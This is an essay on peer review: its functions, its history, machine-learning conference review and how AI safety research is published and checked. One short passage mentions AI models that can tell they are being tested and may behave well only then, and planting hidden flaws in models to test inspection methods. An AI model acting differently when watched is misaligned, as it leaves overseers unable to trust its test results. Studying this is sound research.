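# What Peer Review Does Besides Certifying Quality, and Whether New Fields Such as AI Safety Should Adopt It

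## What peer review is and what it is asked to do

Peer review is the assessment of scholarly work by other experts in the same field. Journals use it to decide which papers to publish, conferences to decide which papers to accept, and funding bodies to decide which projects to fund. In prepublication review, the most common form, a journal publishes a manuscript only after it satisfies experts chosen by an editor. In postpublication review, invited experts or any interested readers assess work that is already public. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) lists the aims of peer review as supporting scientific integrity, correcting errors and making publication and funding decisions more democratic. According to the paper, researchers have not agreed on the function of peer review, which makes its success hard to measure.

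The lack of agreement matters most to fields that are still deciding how to publish, such as existential risk research and AI safety. Existential risk research studies threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Researchers in both fields release much of their work without prepublication review, and they disagree about whether to adopt it.

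### A manuscript's path through a journal

An author submits a manuscript to a journal. *A Troubled Tradition*, in American Scientist, describes how authors often include a list of suggested reviewers and another of scientists who should not see the work. An editor reads the manuscript first and, if the subject does not suit the journal or the result looks too minor, sends it back without consulting anyone. Publishers call this desk rejection, and editors at selective journals reject a large share of submissions this way. Editors at Nature and its sister research journals assess more than 60,000 manuscripts a year, according to the publisher's account, *Inside Nature*.

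If a manuscript passes initial screening, the editor looks for reviewers (the older word is referees), usually two or three people who have worked on the same question and have no close tie to the authors. They are not paid. Each writes a report that describes the manuscript's problems and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor weighs the reports, which may well conflict, and sends the authors a decision.

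Editors rarely accept a paper at this point. The usual favorable decision is an invitation to revise. The authors change the paper and answer the reports point by point, and the editor sends the new version back to the reviewers. In the social sciences, as Aczel and colleagues note, editors often add new reviewers at this stage, who then raise new objections. Throughout, the reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision. After a rejection, most authors try another journal, where the process starts again. One evaluation typically takes several months, and the cycle of rejection and revision can take years.

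Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, instead publish mainly at annual conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the 2025 conference needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers (about thirteen, on those numbers).

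All authors submit by the same deadline. Under the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), the main text may run to nine pages, and a paper that breaks the format or reveals its authors' names may be desk-rejected. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids when assigning papers (NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track guidelines, 2026). The authors then have a short period to answer the reviews. After that, the area chair weighs everything, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) acknowledges that this judgement largely determines the programme.

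A conference with a fixed date has to accept or reject a paper, because it cannot ask for a new experiment and wait six months for it as a journal editor can. Researchers with a promising but flawed paper therefore submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers assess it. Authors also do much of the reviewing. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires people who submit papers to review other submissions, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported.

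Machine learning also has journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which review papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS gave places at its 2026 conference to 88 papers that such journals had already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions* (NeurIPS, 2026).

### Anonymous and open review

In single-anonymous review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. In double-anonymous review, neither side knows who the other is. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for publishers, prefers "anonymized" to the older "blind". It also lists a triple form, in which the deciding editor does not see the names either, and a form in which everyone sees them. Double anonymity is often easy to break in practice. NeurIPS requires it but also lets authors post preprints,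 which are versions made public without waiting for review, under their own names. A reviewer can often find the authors by searching for the title.

Aczel and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "open review". A journal can publish the reports, the editor's letters and the authors' replies, or it can have reviewers sign their names, or both. InPublishing reported that *Nature* now publishes the reports for all primary research articles submitted since June 2025, while reviewers stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. *F1000Research* requires reviewers to sign. Signing may make reviewers more careful and civil, but it may also make junior researchers reluctant to criticise someone who might later sit on a hiring committee.

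### The functions of review

Descriptions of peer review tend to begin with quality control, and some mention nothing else. *Validation vs. Filtration and Designation*, a post on the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, suggests that this focus makes peer review look its worst and overlooks jobs it does more reliably. Five of its functions need separate names.

| Function | Meaning | Example |
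|---|---|---|
| Certification | The public mark that a work has met a venue's standard | A journal adds a paper to its list of accepted articles |
| Filtering | Deciding which work gets readers' attention | An editor with room for ten papers picks them from two hundred |
| Error correction | Finding mistakes in a work and getting them fixed or made known | A reviewer sees that an average does not match the data, and the authors recalculate it |
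| Signalling | Conveying something about a work, its author or its field to people who cannot judge the work themselves | A civil servant trusts a study because a respected journal published it |
| Credit for careers | Turning publications into evidence for jobs, promotion and grants | A hiring committee counts a candidate's conference papers |

Filtering has two parts. In journal sorting, editors and reviewers choose among submitted papers. Author screening happens earlier and out of sight, when authors who expect a tough review hold back a weak paper or send it to a less demanding journal. Certification, the mark a paper gets for passing review, is also easy to confuse with signalling, which is what an outsider learns from seeing that mark.

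People who know peer review well disagree about which of its functions matters most. When Nature announced that it would publish reviewers' reports as standard, its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the purpose of peer review is to make the paper better, as InPublishing reported. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) says its primary value is that it lets scientists trust one another's findings, and that this may extend to trust in policy decisions. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, point out that publication decisions also influence hiring, promotion and funding. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Ben Recht's blog, argues that this career function has displaced the others. It says that ICML received more than 33,000 submissions, and that its reviewers would approve some 20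 to 25 percent of them as fit for a CV.

Peer review can perform one of its functions without the others, as a hypothetical paper shows. Two researchers build a tool that reads a language model's internal signals and predicts when the model is about to give a false answer. They report 95 percent accuracy and submit the paper to a conference. One reviewer notices that some of the test questions also appear in the data used to tune the tool. The researchers repeat the test on fresh questions, accuracy drops to 80 percent, and they revise their claims to match. Another reviewer thinks the advance is too small for the conference, the area chair agrees, and the paper is rejected. The researchers post the corrected version as a preprint. Engineers at several companies start using the tool, and within a year the preprint has more readers than most of the papers the conference accepted.

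Error correction worked well here. The conference did not certify the paper, and its sorting pointed readers away from it, though they found it anyway. An official who consults only accepted papers will never see it. An author who applies for a university post has an influential result that the hiring committee will not count.

### How the functions accumulated

Henry Oldenburg, who founded the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society of London in 1665, printed what he thought was worth printing. A popular story dates peer review to that year and says he asked experts which papers to print. In *Peer Review*, the historian Melinda Baldwin (2020) traces the story to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton. She recounts that later historians, including Adrian Johns and Aileen Fyfe, went back to the early journal and found nothing that resembles modern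 refereeing.

Learned societies in the eighteenth century vetted papers, chiefly to protect their reputations and to keep out anything seditious or heretical. In 1752 the Royal Society put a committee in charge of the *Transactions* to select its papers. From that year until 1957, the Society also printed a notice in the journal expressly declining to certify the papers and leaving responsibility for the facts and reasoning with the authors.

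Refereeing proper began in 1831, when William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, proposed to the Society that two Fellows write a signed report on each paper. The Society would publish the reports in its new periodical, the *Proceedings*. Whewell hoped they would start discussions and fill pages. He and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it, and struggled to draft a report that both would sign. Within a few years the Society was keeping the reports confidential and using them to decide what to print.

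Authors did not normally see the reports, so the reports could improve a paper only if someone passed the comments on. George Gabriel Stokes, one of the Society's secretaries for decades, did so in private letters. By the 1890s the Society was short of money, so it was also asking referees whether a paper could be shorter and use fewer illustrations.

Toward the end of the century, scientists began to complain that there were too many papers and that too many of them were bad. They came to see referees as gatekeepers for the whole scientific literature, rather than as advisers to a single editor. Even so, many of the best journals had no referees. *Nature* relied on its editorial staff, and the French Académie des Sciences did without outside reports in its *Comptes rendus* because it wanted to publish quickly. Baldwin judges that the choice was logistical and that journals lost no standing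 by going without referees.

Albert Einstein quarrelled with the American journal *Physical Review* during this mixed period. *Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick, 2005) reconstructs the quarrel from letters and the journal's logbook. On 1 June 1936 the journal received a paper in which Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. A year earlier the editor, John Tate, had sent a far more controversial paper by Einstein, Rosen and Boris Podolsky to press the day after it arrived, apparently without a referee. This time he waited a month and then consulted the relativist Howard Percy Robertson.

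Einstein and Rosen had found that their solution for a gravitational wave broke down at certain points, and they took this as proof that no such wave was possible. Robertson's ten-page referee report traced the fault to their choice of coordinates. Longitude is similarly undefined at the North Pole, though nothing is physically unusual there. Switching to cylindrical coordinates removed the apparent difficulty.

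Einstein answered that he and Rosen "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed", dismissed the comments as erroneous and withdrew the paper. The *Journal of the Franklin Institute* then accepted it with the error still in it. The paper was corrected through conversation, after Robertson returned to Princeton, befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and went through the argument with him until they found a mistake. Einstein said he had found an error himself the night before, and he rewrote the conclusions at the proof stage. A note in the published version, reprinted in *Expanding the record on Einstein and peer review* (Blume, 2006), thanks Robertson for his "friendly assistance".

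The referee was right, but his report changed nothing because the author could take the paper to a less demanding journal. One case involving such a famous author cannot show how often this happens. It does show that a referee can find an error without getting it fixed, and that a journal can accept a paper whose central claim is false.

Outside review became compulsory only after the Second World War, partly because of workload. The editorial board of *Science* refereed papers itself until the 1950s, when its members tired of the job and began to send papers out. *Physical Review* made refereeing its official policy for every paper only in the 1960s, according to *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017), also by Baldwin.

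Baldwin looks to American politics to explain why scientists came to treat refereeing as a condition of respectability, since workload does not explain it. Government spending on research had risen steeply, and in the 1970s members of Congress began to attack particular grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) as frivolous. Congressman John Conlan demanded the referees' names and reports. At hearings in July 1975, scientists and officials defended peer review as indispensable to science. The NSF kept the names secret, but it promised applicants the full reports and gave referees' opinions more weight.

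The settlement reassured legislators about public money and left the judging to scientists. This signalling role came more than a century after Whewell's proposal. The phrase "peer review" spread in the same years, from medicine and grant-making to journals. Other countries followed more slowly. In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet* in London were still complaining that Americans expected far too much of peer review, though the journal later used more referees for fear of losing American authors and readers. According to *Peer review* (2016), from Harvard's Department of the History of Science, the historian Alex Csiszar argues that the pivotal moments in refereeing came when the public status of science was being renegotiated.

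Preprint servers then let researchers distribute results without waiting for a journal. Physicists had long mailed drafts to one another, and in 1991 Paul Ginsparg started the electronic archive that became arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. A similar server for biology, bioRxiv, opened in 2013. Preprints did not carry a journal's approval, however, and Physics Today observed in 2017 that readers may regard a paper that appears only on arXiv as somewhat questionable. Researchers still relied largely on journals for certification and career credit, although some critics now want to abolish prepublication review.

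### Where existential risk research and AI safety appear

Existential risk research grew out of philosophy and the study of risk, and, like work in those disciplines, some of it still appears in books and in refereed journals such as *Futures* and *Global Policy*. Research institutes also post reports on their own websites. Researchers usually ask colleagues to comment on these reports, but no independent editor can block publication.

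AI safety relies much less on journals. Researchers usually post a technical paper on arXiv as soon as they finish it, and it may reach a conference some months later or never. AI companies publish research on their own sites, and with a major new model they usually release a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Company staff write these documents, sometimes with results from outside testers, and the company decides when they are ready.

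Much of the more conceptual work appears on forums. The best known is the AI Alignment Forum, which opened under that name on 29 October 2018 and replaced a smaller site from around 2015. Its founders wanted a place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could get started, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Comments there can arrive within hours and serve as informal postpublication review. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 work, appeared both as a series of posts on the forum and as a preprint. It introduced much of the vocabulary for AI systems that acquire their own goals in training.

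Workshops, which come between the forum and the conference, are short meetings on a single theme, attached to a large conference and suited to early results. NeurIPS (2026) picked 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and typically lets each one issue its own call for papers. The conference therefore vets the organisers and their plans, and the organisers decide the standard for individual papers. Authors often take the same work to a full conference later. The main conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and the machine-learning journals accept safety papers alongside other work. A group of researchers has also set out to start a dedicated venue for the field, the Alignment Journal.

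One finding may therefore exist as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, each checked to a different degree. A newcomer who finds one of these versions through a search engine cannot easily tell what checking it has had.

### Why many of the claims are hard to test

In most sciences a reviewer can, at least in principle, check a claim against ground truth, such as an outcome or a proof. Another laboratory can repeat a chemical synthesis, and a mathematician can follow a proof line by line. Much existential risk research has no comparable check. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and if it did happen, nobody would be left to compare it with the forecast. If a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at one in ten, a century without one would not show the estimate to be wrong, since that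 was always the more likely outcome. Near misses, such as false alarms of nuclear attack, offer some evidence, but someone still has to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

Claims in AI safety often concern systems that nobody has built yet. An experiment on a current model shows how that model behaves, but applying the result to a much more capable successor requires a further inference. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Researchers have no agreed way to measure "deception" or "goals" in a machine, so two teams can look at the same output and disagree about whether it shows either one. Outsiders may also lack the means to repeat a company's experiment, above all the model and enough computing power.

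Plenty of AI safety work avoids these problems. For example, researchers can plant a hidden flaw in a model and test whether an inspection method finds it. Because they know the right answer in advance, a reviewer can check the method's score. But a reviewer cannot yet check whether results on planted flaws carry over to flaws that arise on their own in training.

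## The case for adopting conventional peer review

When no outcome or proof can settle a claim, readers have to rely on somebody's judgement. Supporters of conventional review want that judgement to come from specialists with no tie to the author, before the work appears. The philosopher David Thorstad argued for this in a June 2023 essay on his blog *Reflective Altruism*. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Its members and donors have written or paid for much of the research on existential risk and AI safety.

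The essay opens with a passage from *Doing EA Better*, a long critique published five months earlier under the shared pseudonym ConcernedEAs. About ten members of the movement wrote it, most of them working on existential risk. They objected that the movement treats blog posts by its prominent members as settled knowledge, although the bloggers often have little training in the subject and sometimes spent 30 hours or less on the research. The posts then appear in bibliographies and on reading lists for newcomers, even when the bloggers never meant them to be treated as authoritative. One example is the practice of ranking problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which guides large funding decisions but which the critics thought had received surprisingly little academic scrutiny.

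The critics valued blog posts for opening discussions and letting newcomers join in, but they wanted peer-reviewed research for important decisions, teaching materials and statements to the public. They would also accept "genuinely equivalent processes", provided the reviewers were specialists from outside the movement. Thorstad's essay leaves less room for such equivalents.

### Thorstad's argument

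Thorstad starts from the premise that a scholarly article should build on earlier work and add something to it, and that only a few readers can tell whether a particular article does. Everyone else, including most academics, would have to take the author's word for it, so journals recruit reviewers who can tell. These reviewers usually hold a doctorate and have published on the subject.

Anonymity lets these specialists criticise a paper without fear that its author will retaliate. Editors can also refuse to publish until the authors have dealt with the objections. Reviewers and editors depend on each other, because authors can ignore an anonymous expert who has no influence over publication, and an editor without expert advice will often reject the wrong papers.

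Suppose a research institute estimates the chance that an engineered virus will cause human extinction. A government adviser who reads the report cannot tell whether its assumptions about transmission are reasonable, but an epidemiologist can. If the institute funds her work, she may tell its staff only that the figures look a little high. As an anonymous referee for a journal, she can write that the figures are wrong, and the editor can refuse to publish the paper until the institute defends or changes them.

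ConcernedEAs, a group of anonymous critics, describe a case in which authors had many reviewers but little independence. They say that *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's paper criticising effective altruism's approach to existential risk, went through 27 revisions and almost as many reviewers. They also say that several senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. This is one side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, colleagues who share a funder can be as demanding as any referee and still judge a paper partly by whether it might offend that funder.

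Dan Elton, who has published in physics and on AI in healthcare, also argues in *A Defense of Peer Review* that peer review can prevent wasted effort. His example is LK-99, a material whose discoverers announced online that it conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Laboratories dropped other work to make samples, and theorists wrote papers explaining an effect that turned out not to exist. Elton thinks they could have avoided this by listening to experts, who had called the claim junk from the first day. But those experts gave their opinion publicly, without any journal, and the laboratories went ahead anyway. The episode is a good argument for consulting specialists about bold claims, but a weaker one for withholding work until they have reviewed it, since a journal's rejection would not have removed the announcement from the internet.

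### Six contrasts with blogs, forums and commissioned reviews

Thorstad finds six differences between journal review and the checks that most writing in effective altruism receives. These differences don't apply equally to online posts and to reports that a foundation hires people to review.

| | Journal | Blog or forum | Report with commissioned reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Independent and scholarly | A site devoted to one cause, often with a settled outlook | The foundation behind the report |
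| Timing of review | Before publication | After publication | Before publication |
| Reviewers | Specialists with a record in the subject | Anyone who wants to comment | People the foundation selects, some with thinner records |
| Anonymity | Authors do not learn reviewers' names | Comments are public | Authors learn the names, and the reviews may go online |
| Power over the text | The editor can demand changes or reject | None | Reviewers can only advise |
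| Decision to publish | Open until review ends | Already taken | In effect already taken |

Contrary to Thorstad's complaint about timing, authors can revise a post in response to reviewers whenever they like, and more easily than they could change a journal article. But nobody can make them do it, and readers who saw the first version may never return.

Forum users can also be anonymous, since they can write under pseudonyms, as ConcernedEAs did. But a journal's editor knows who the referee is and can vouch for the referee's competence, while readers have no such assurance about a pseudonymous commenter. They may rely on the comment's votes instead, which ConcernedEAs found misleading. When ConcernedEAs wrote, some established users of the EA Forum had votes worth 10 or even 16 times a newcomer's, and the site hid comments whose score fell too low, so a few of these users could hide a critic's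 comment by voting it down.

Thorstad's example of commissioned review is Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the movement at the time, which hired academics to review some of its reports and told the authors the reviewers' names. He expected such reviewers to soften their criticism to stay on good terms with a foundation that paid them well. In a later forum comment, Thorstad recalled that not all of these reviews were enthusiastic and that the foundation did not always act on them. Some academics, then, were willing to criticise under their own names. But they had no power over the result, and Thorstad had never heard of the foundation scrapping a report after a bad review.

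### Quality and trust

Thorstad gives effective altruists two reasons to value peer review. His quality argument is that review picks out better manuscripts and improves them. As evidence, he cites a survey of researchers and studies that link reviewers' verdicts to later citations. His trust argument is that sceptical scholars will not read work that has avoided review. They see confident and startling claims, such as a sizeable chance that AI will soon kill everyone, from people who often lack academic credentials, and they stop reading when they find mistakes about their own subjects. Thorstad offers the trust argument even to people who think little of peer review, because authors with surprising conclusions need the usual marks of legitimacy more than others do.

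Thorstad illustrates both with Conjecture, an AI safety company. In 2023, critics judged most of its public research to be low quality and below even the standard for a workshop paper. They advised the company to set up internal peer review before releasing results. Conjecture called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer the main points in detail. Thorstad thinks a company that will not meet even this modest demand gives outsiders little reason for confidence. However, the critics had published their assessment on a forum, so the case also shows that postpublication review can do some of what he wants journals to do.

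Even if the quality argument were false, the trust argument would still hold for an author who wants a hearing now. If philosophers read only refereed papers, an author has to get past referees to reach them, even if the referees judge papers badly. The same is true of some routes into policy. A researcher in solar geoengineering, the study of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, reported in a forum discussion that unreviewed climate work does not get into the United Nations' climate assessments.

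In the long run, the trust argument depends on the quality argument. Scholars ignore unreviewed work because they believe that review separates good papers from bad ones. If they learned that referees' verdicts were no better than chance, they would have no reason to keep ignoring it, though the habit might last for years. Acceptance would also no longer show that authors had confidence in their work, because a weak paper would be as likely to be accepted as a strong one, and its author would have no reason to hold it back.

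The trust argument alone also gives readers no reason to rely on peer review, even if it gives authors a reason to seek it. If a journal's reviewers cannot tell a sound forecast of catastrophe from a poor one, a minister who believes a forecast because the journal accepted it is no better informed, and may act on a bad forecast with more conviction.

Thorstad offers little evidence that scholars refuse to read unreviewed work. He writes that almost any faculty member at a leading university would confirm it, but he cites no survey. An author who replied to his essay reported that other researchers had cited the preprint of their paper 97 times and the peer-reviewed version 7 times, and could remember only one person objecting to the lack of review, on the EA Forum. These counts show that some researchers were willing to cite the preprint, but not whether they included the sceptics Thorstad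 has in mind. People who find a preprint first also often keep citing it after a journal publishes the paper, which may explain some of the gap between the two counts.

Disciplines probably differ in how much a lack of peer review should count against a paper. Where nearly all good researchers submit their work to journals, readers can reasonably be suspicious of a paper that has not been reviewed. That inference may hold in philosophy or climate science, but an AI researcher answering a question on the forum argued that it fails in AI, and especially in AI safety, because many good researchers there think little of review and skip it.

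A further difficulty is that journals can review a field's work only if their editors will consider its subject. Thorstad has found that many will not, even when the paper is a critique. He reports that leading journals most often reject his critiques of effective altruism because referees or editors think the targets too weak to deserve a reply. One of these papers dealt with power-seeking theorems, which some researchers take to show that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected it, partly out of worry that a rebuttal would make the arguments look like science. Other critiques of his passed review, so journals do not exclude the subject entirely. But that editor would probably be at least as reluctant to publish a defense of such arguments, and the journal's readers will not learn what is wrong with them.

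### What researchers think of review

The survey Thorstad cites for the quality argument is better evidence for the trust argument. Mark Ware and Mike Monkman ran it for the Publishing Research Consortium, a group of publishers and their associations. *Peer Review: Benefits, Perceptions and Alternatives* (Ware 2008) summarises the answers of 3,040 academics. 93 percent disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, 85 percent agreed that it greatly helps scientific communication, and 83 percent believed that without it there would be no control. About 90 percent thought review had improved their own last published paper. They most often mentioned better presentation, and 64 percent reported that reviewers had found scientific errors.

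The same academics were less sure about the system as it stood. Although 64 percent were satisfied with it, 32 percent thought it needed a complete overhaul and only 35 percent disagreed. Support had fallen by Ware's 2015 follow-up, which *Survey on open peer review* compares with his 2007 results. The share who thought review helps communication fell from 85 to 75 percent, and the share who thought it holds communication back rose from 19 to 26 percent.

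*Double blind peer reviews are fairer and more objective, say academics* (Kmietowicz, 2008) reports that 7.7 percent of the more than 40,000 authors and editors whom Ware and Monkman approached responded. The others may have held similar views, or they may have cared less about peer review, and the results don't show which.

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *What do authors expect from peer review* (2015), the publishing consultant Phil Davis examined this problem in a similar survey by the publisher Taylor & Francis. Only 5.5 percent of the scientists and medical researchers had replied, yet the publisher claimed a margin of error below two percentage points for this group. That calculation requires a random sample, but these respondents had chosen to fill in a long questionnaire. A member of the publisher's staff answered that nobody could dismiss the views of some 7,400 researchers and that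 comparable surveys had similar response rates. Davis replied that his own last two surveys of scholarly authors had response rates of 44 and 46 percent.

Davis had a deeper objection that would hold even if everyone had answered the survey. Peer review is a collection of tools for different jobs, such as catching plagiarism or judging importance, and measuring approval of the whole collection doesn't show which tools work. Ware and Monkman's question about authors' last published papers has a similar limit. Authors can report the errors that reviewers found but can't count the ones that reviewers missed, and the question leaves out papers that were never published. Ware acknowledged that there was little scientific evidence that review guarantees quality. He also noted a widespread belief that a persistent author can get almost any genuine academic manuscript into a peer-reviewed journal.

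A survey of users can show what they expect and what they say they would do. If most academics believe that there would be no control in science without peer review, many of them will distrust a field that does without it, whether or not they are right. The survey also gives some support to Thorstad's point about anonymity, since 47 percent of reviewers told Ware and Monkman that they would be less likely to review if the author learned their name. The survey is a poor guide to alternatives. Although 57 percent rejected the idea that postpublication review could be as powerful as formal review, only 8 percent had experienced it as authors, and those who had were considerably more likely to call it effective.

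### Criticism that journal reviewers missed

The author with the 97 citations also compared the journal reviewers' comments with those on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. Neither set was better in every respect, but in hindsight the author thought the strongest criticism had come only from LessWrong and Twitter. Critics there pointed out that growth the paper had treated as exponential was faster than exponential, partly because of post-training, the further training a model receives after its main training run.

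This is one paper, and its author chose which criticism to call the strongest. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a journal asks two or three people while a forum post may reach hundreds, one of whom may know the fact that matters. Thorstad's case for specialists depends on an editor being able to identify in advance who will have the relevant knowledge. In a field as young and fast-moving as AI, that person may have no doctorate or publications.

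Specialist referees also bring their own convictions. In a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, Thorstad originally wrote that this value would be far from astronomical under many assumptions. A referee found the claim too weak because they thought only assumptions that made the value extremely small were worth considering. Thorstad strengthened the sentence to say that, under many assumptions, projects with near-term benefits would be worth more than those aimed at the distant future. He regards this as writing for his audience, but an author on the other side of the debate might call it pressure to adopt the referee's opinion.

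Defenders of review point out on the same forums that authors do not have to choose between journal review and open criticism, since anyone can go on criticising a paper after a journal has published it. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, combines methods in another way, sometimes paying academics from outside the movement to review its reports and sometimes submitting work to journals. An author can also post a preprint, revise it in response to comments and then send it to a journal. ConcernedEAs could accept that order, because they welcome unreviewed work as a way to start a discussion but object to relying on it for important decisions. Posting first fits less well with the view in Thorstad's essay that review should keep poor work from being published at all.

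## The case for publishing first and reviewing afterwards

An author who posts a preprint and then sends it to a journal still waits for the journal to decide whether the paper counts as a publication. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Heesen and Bright want to end that wait in every discipline by abolishing prepublication review. Habgood-Coote, reviewing a book on peer review in philosophy, calls people who share this aim "revolutionaries".

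Heesen and Bright propose that authors decide when a paper is ready and publish it in an open archive much like arXiv. Other researchers would comment, and the authors would post new versions in reply. Journals would remain as curated collections, with editors and reviewers choosing among papers that anyone can already read. Heesen and Bright admit that "abolishing" may sound more drastic than the change they want, which is to publish papers before review rather than after it. In parts of mathematics and physics, researchers already treat a paper as published once it is on arXiv, and see later acceptance by a journal as something like a prize.

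In a plain-language version from 2022, Bright and Heesen compare the system to Reddit and to the film site Rotten Tomatoes. Researchers would vote on papers, and readers could sort them by everyone's scores or only by those of certified experts, such as people with a doctorate in the subject. The mathematician Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, adds "forking" from software development. Any qualified reader could copy a paper and develop the copy, while the archive records which version came from which and so who deserves credit. Lorig notes that every component of this scheme already exists somewhere, though that doesn't show how the components would work together.

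### How Heesen and Bright keep score

Heesen and Bright judge the two systems by how efficiently they produce knowledge, roughly the most knowledge in the least time. Fairness counts only where it affects efficiency. They imagine scoring both systems on each aspect of scientific life that abolishing prepublication review might change. A system gets a one if there is clear reason to think it does better on that aspect, and both get a zero if present evidence favours neither.

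| Verdict | Aspects of science | Keep review | Abolish review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition helps | Speed of sharing, use of researchers' time, the gender gap in publication, library budgets, careers, editors' power | 0 | 1 for each |
| No difference | Sorting papers by quality, detecting fraud, following fashion, the incentives that come from lasting recognition | 0 | 0 |
| Unresolved | The guarantee for outsiders, the Matthew effect | 0 | 0 |

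Abolishing prepublication review does at least as well as keeping it on every criterion in the comparison, a pattern called weak dominance. It therefore comes out ahead or tied however the criteria are weighted, so nobody has to decide how much speed matters compared with library budgets.

Sorting gets zeros because Heesen and Bright think the available evidence gives little reason to believe that review does it well. The guarantee for outsiders gets zeros for a different reason, which is that nobody knows what would replace it. It could still matter more than all six gains together. Heesen and Bright say that their conclusion is uncertain for this reason and that it concerns only the current balance of evidence.

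### The expected gains

The simplest benefit of publishing first is speed. While a paper is with referees, other researchers can't build on it and may waste months repeating it. Heesen and Bright acknowledge that well-connected researchers already send each other drafts, so abolishing pre-publication review would mostly help everyone else. AI researchers already get most of this benefit by routinely posting preprints, without their conferences having to give up review.

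Their argument about time relies more on assumption. Under the proposal, referees would choose what to read instead of reading what editors send them. Heesen and Bright count any resulting change as an improvement, even a fall in total reviewing, because they think researchers are the best judges of their own time. This is doubtful when most of the benefit goes to other people. A careful report may take a day to write and save a hundred readers an hour each, but a researcher who considers only their own work won't write it. Heesen and Bright reply that referees get little reward now either, and that public reviews might at least earn them some recognition.

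Heesen and Bright make a similar assumption about the gender gap. Men publish more papers than women on average. The evidence that referees are biased against women is mixed, but there is good evidence that women expect bias and hold their papers to a higher standard because of it. Without referees, women might publish more papers or men might polish theirs more. Heesen and Bright don't know which would happen, but they would consider either a gain.

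According to a 2008 report, British research libraries each spent between £208,000 and £1,386,000 a year on journal subscriptions. Publishing and distributing an article cost about £4,000, while a later estimate put the cost of running arXiv at about $10 per article. The two figures don't cover the same work, since arXiv doesn't referee or copy-edit articles. Heesen and Bright would spend part of the savings on copy-editors employed by libraries. They concede that open-access journals could free much of this money while keeping prepublication review.

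They distinguish two kinds of career credit. Short-run credit comes from getting a paper into a journal, and is greater for a more prestigious journal. It arrives soon after the authors finish the paper and depends on how much an editor and up to three reviewers predict other researchers will use it. Long-run credit comes from what other researchers later do with the paper, such as citing it, giving it a prize or putting it in a textbook. An unused paper in a famous journal has plenty of short-run credit and almost no long-run credit, while the rejected preprint on predicting a model's false answers, in the earlier example, has almost no short-run credit and plenty of long-run credit.

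Heesen and Bright think long-run credit is the better measure of a paper's worth, because it reflects the opinions of more people, who have had longer to form them. They argue that a university that insists on counting citations should count those to a researcher's own articles instead of the average for the journals they appeared in, though they don't defend citation counts as such. Relying on long-run credit would also leave less power with editors, who now have the deciding vote on many papers.

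Someone who has just finished a doctorate has had no time to earn long-run credit. Heesen and Bright suggest that hiring committees could read candidates' work themselves or keep using journals, which would still select papers after publication. A committee with two hundred applicants can closely read the work of only a few, so most committees would probably use the journals. Junior researchers would then still depend on editors' decisions, and the gain for careers would be smaller than it appears in the table.

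### Where they expect no change

The zeros for sorting are the most surprising part of the table, since most people think sorting is what review is for. Heesen and Bright argue that readers learn very little from the fact that a paper passed review somewhere, because there are so many journals with such different standards. They also doubt that better papers go to more prestigious journals, which is the only other way journals could sort them. They cite studies in which high-ranking journals retracted more papers than others and showed no sounder methods, and studies in which two reviewers of the same paper agreed little more often than chance.

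They also question the ideal behind sorting. A researcher needs the combination of earlier papers that will help with the next project, and those may not be the most admired ones. A dull paper describing a good dataset can be more useful than a celebrated one.

Heesen and Bright point out that several notorious frauds passed review without any sign that the referees had been careless. Referees read a paper but do not repeat the experiment. Heesen and Bright do not rely on the common criticism that referees make science follow fashion, because they think authors who want citations would have to please their colleagues anyway.

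Heesen and Bright accept that referees' comments can improve papers, and expect researchers to keep commenting out of curiosity, collegiality and a wish to use new results early. Authors would be free to ignore criticism they thought mistaken, a freedom Heesen and Bright value. Thorstad, however, sees the editor's power to insist on an answer as one of the main advantages of a journal. Authors are sometimes right to resist a referee and sometimes wrong, so the disagreement depends on how often each happens.

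### The guarantee for outsiders

Heesen and Bright concede that two problems are harder for them to answer. One is that journalists, officials and scientists in other fields now treat peer review as a stamp of approval. At a minimum, a paper that passed review has convinced at least one fairly disinterested expert that it was worth publishing. Outsiders can't easily make that judgement themselves, and they may do harm if they act on bad research.

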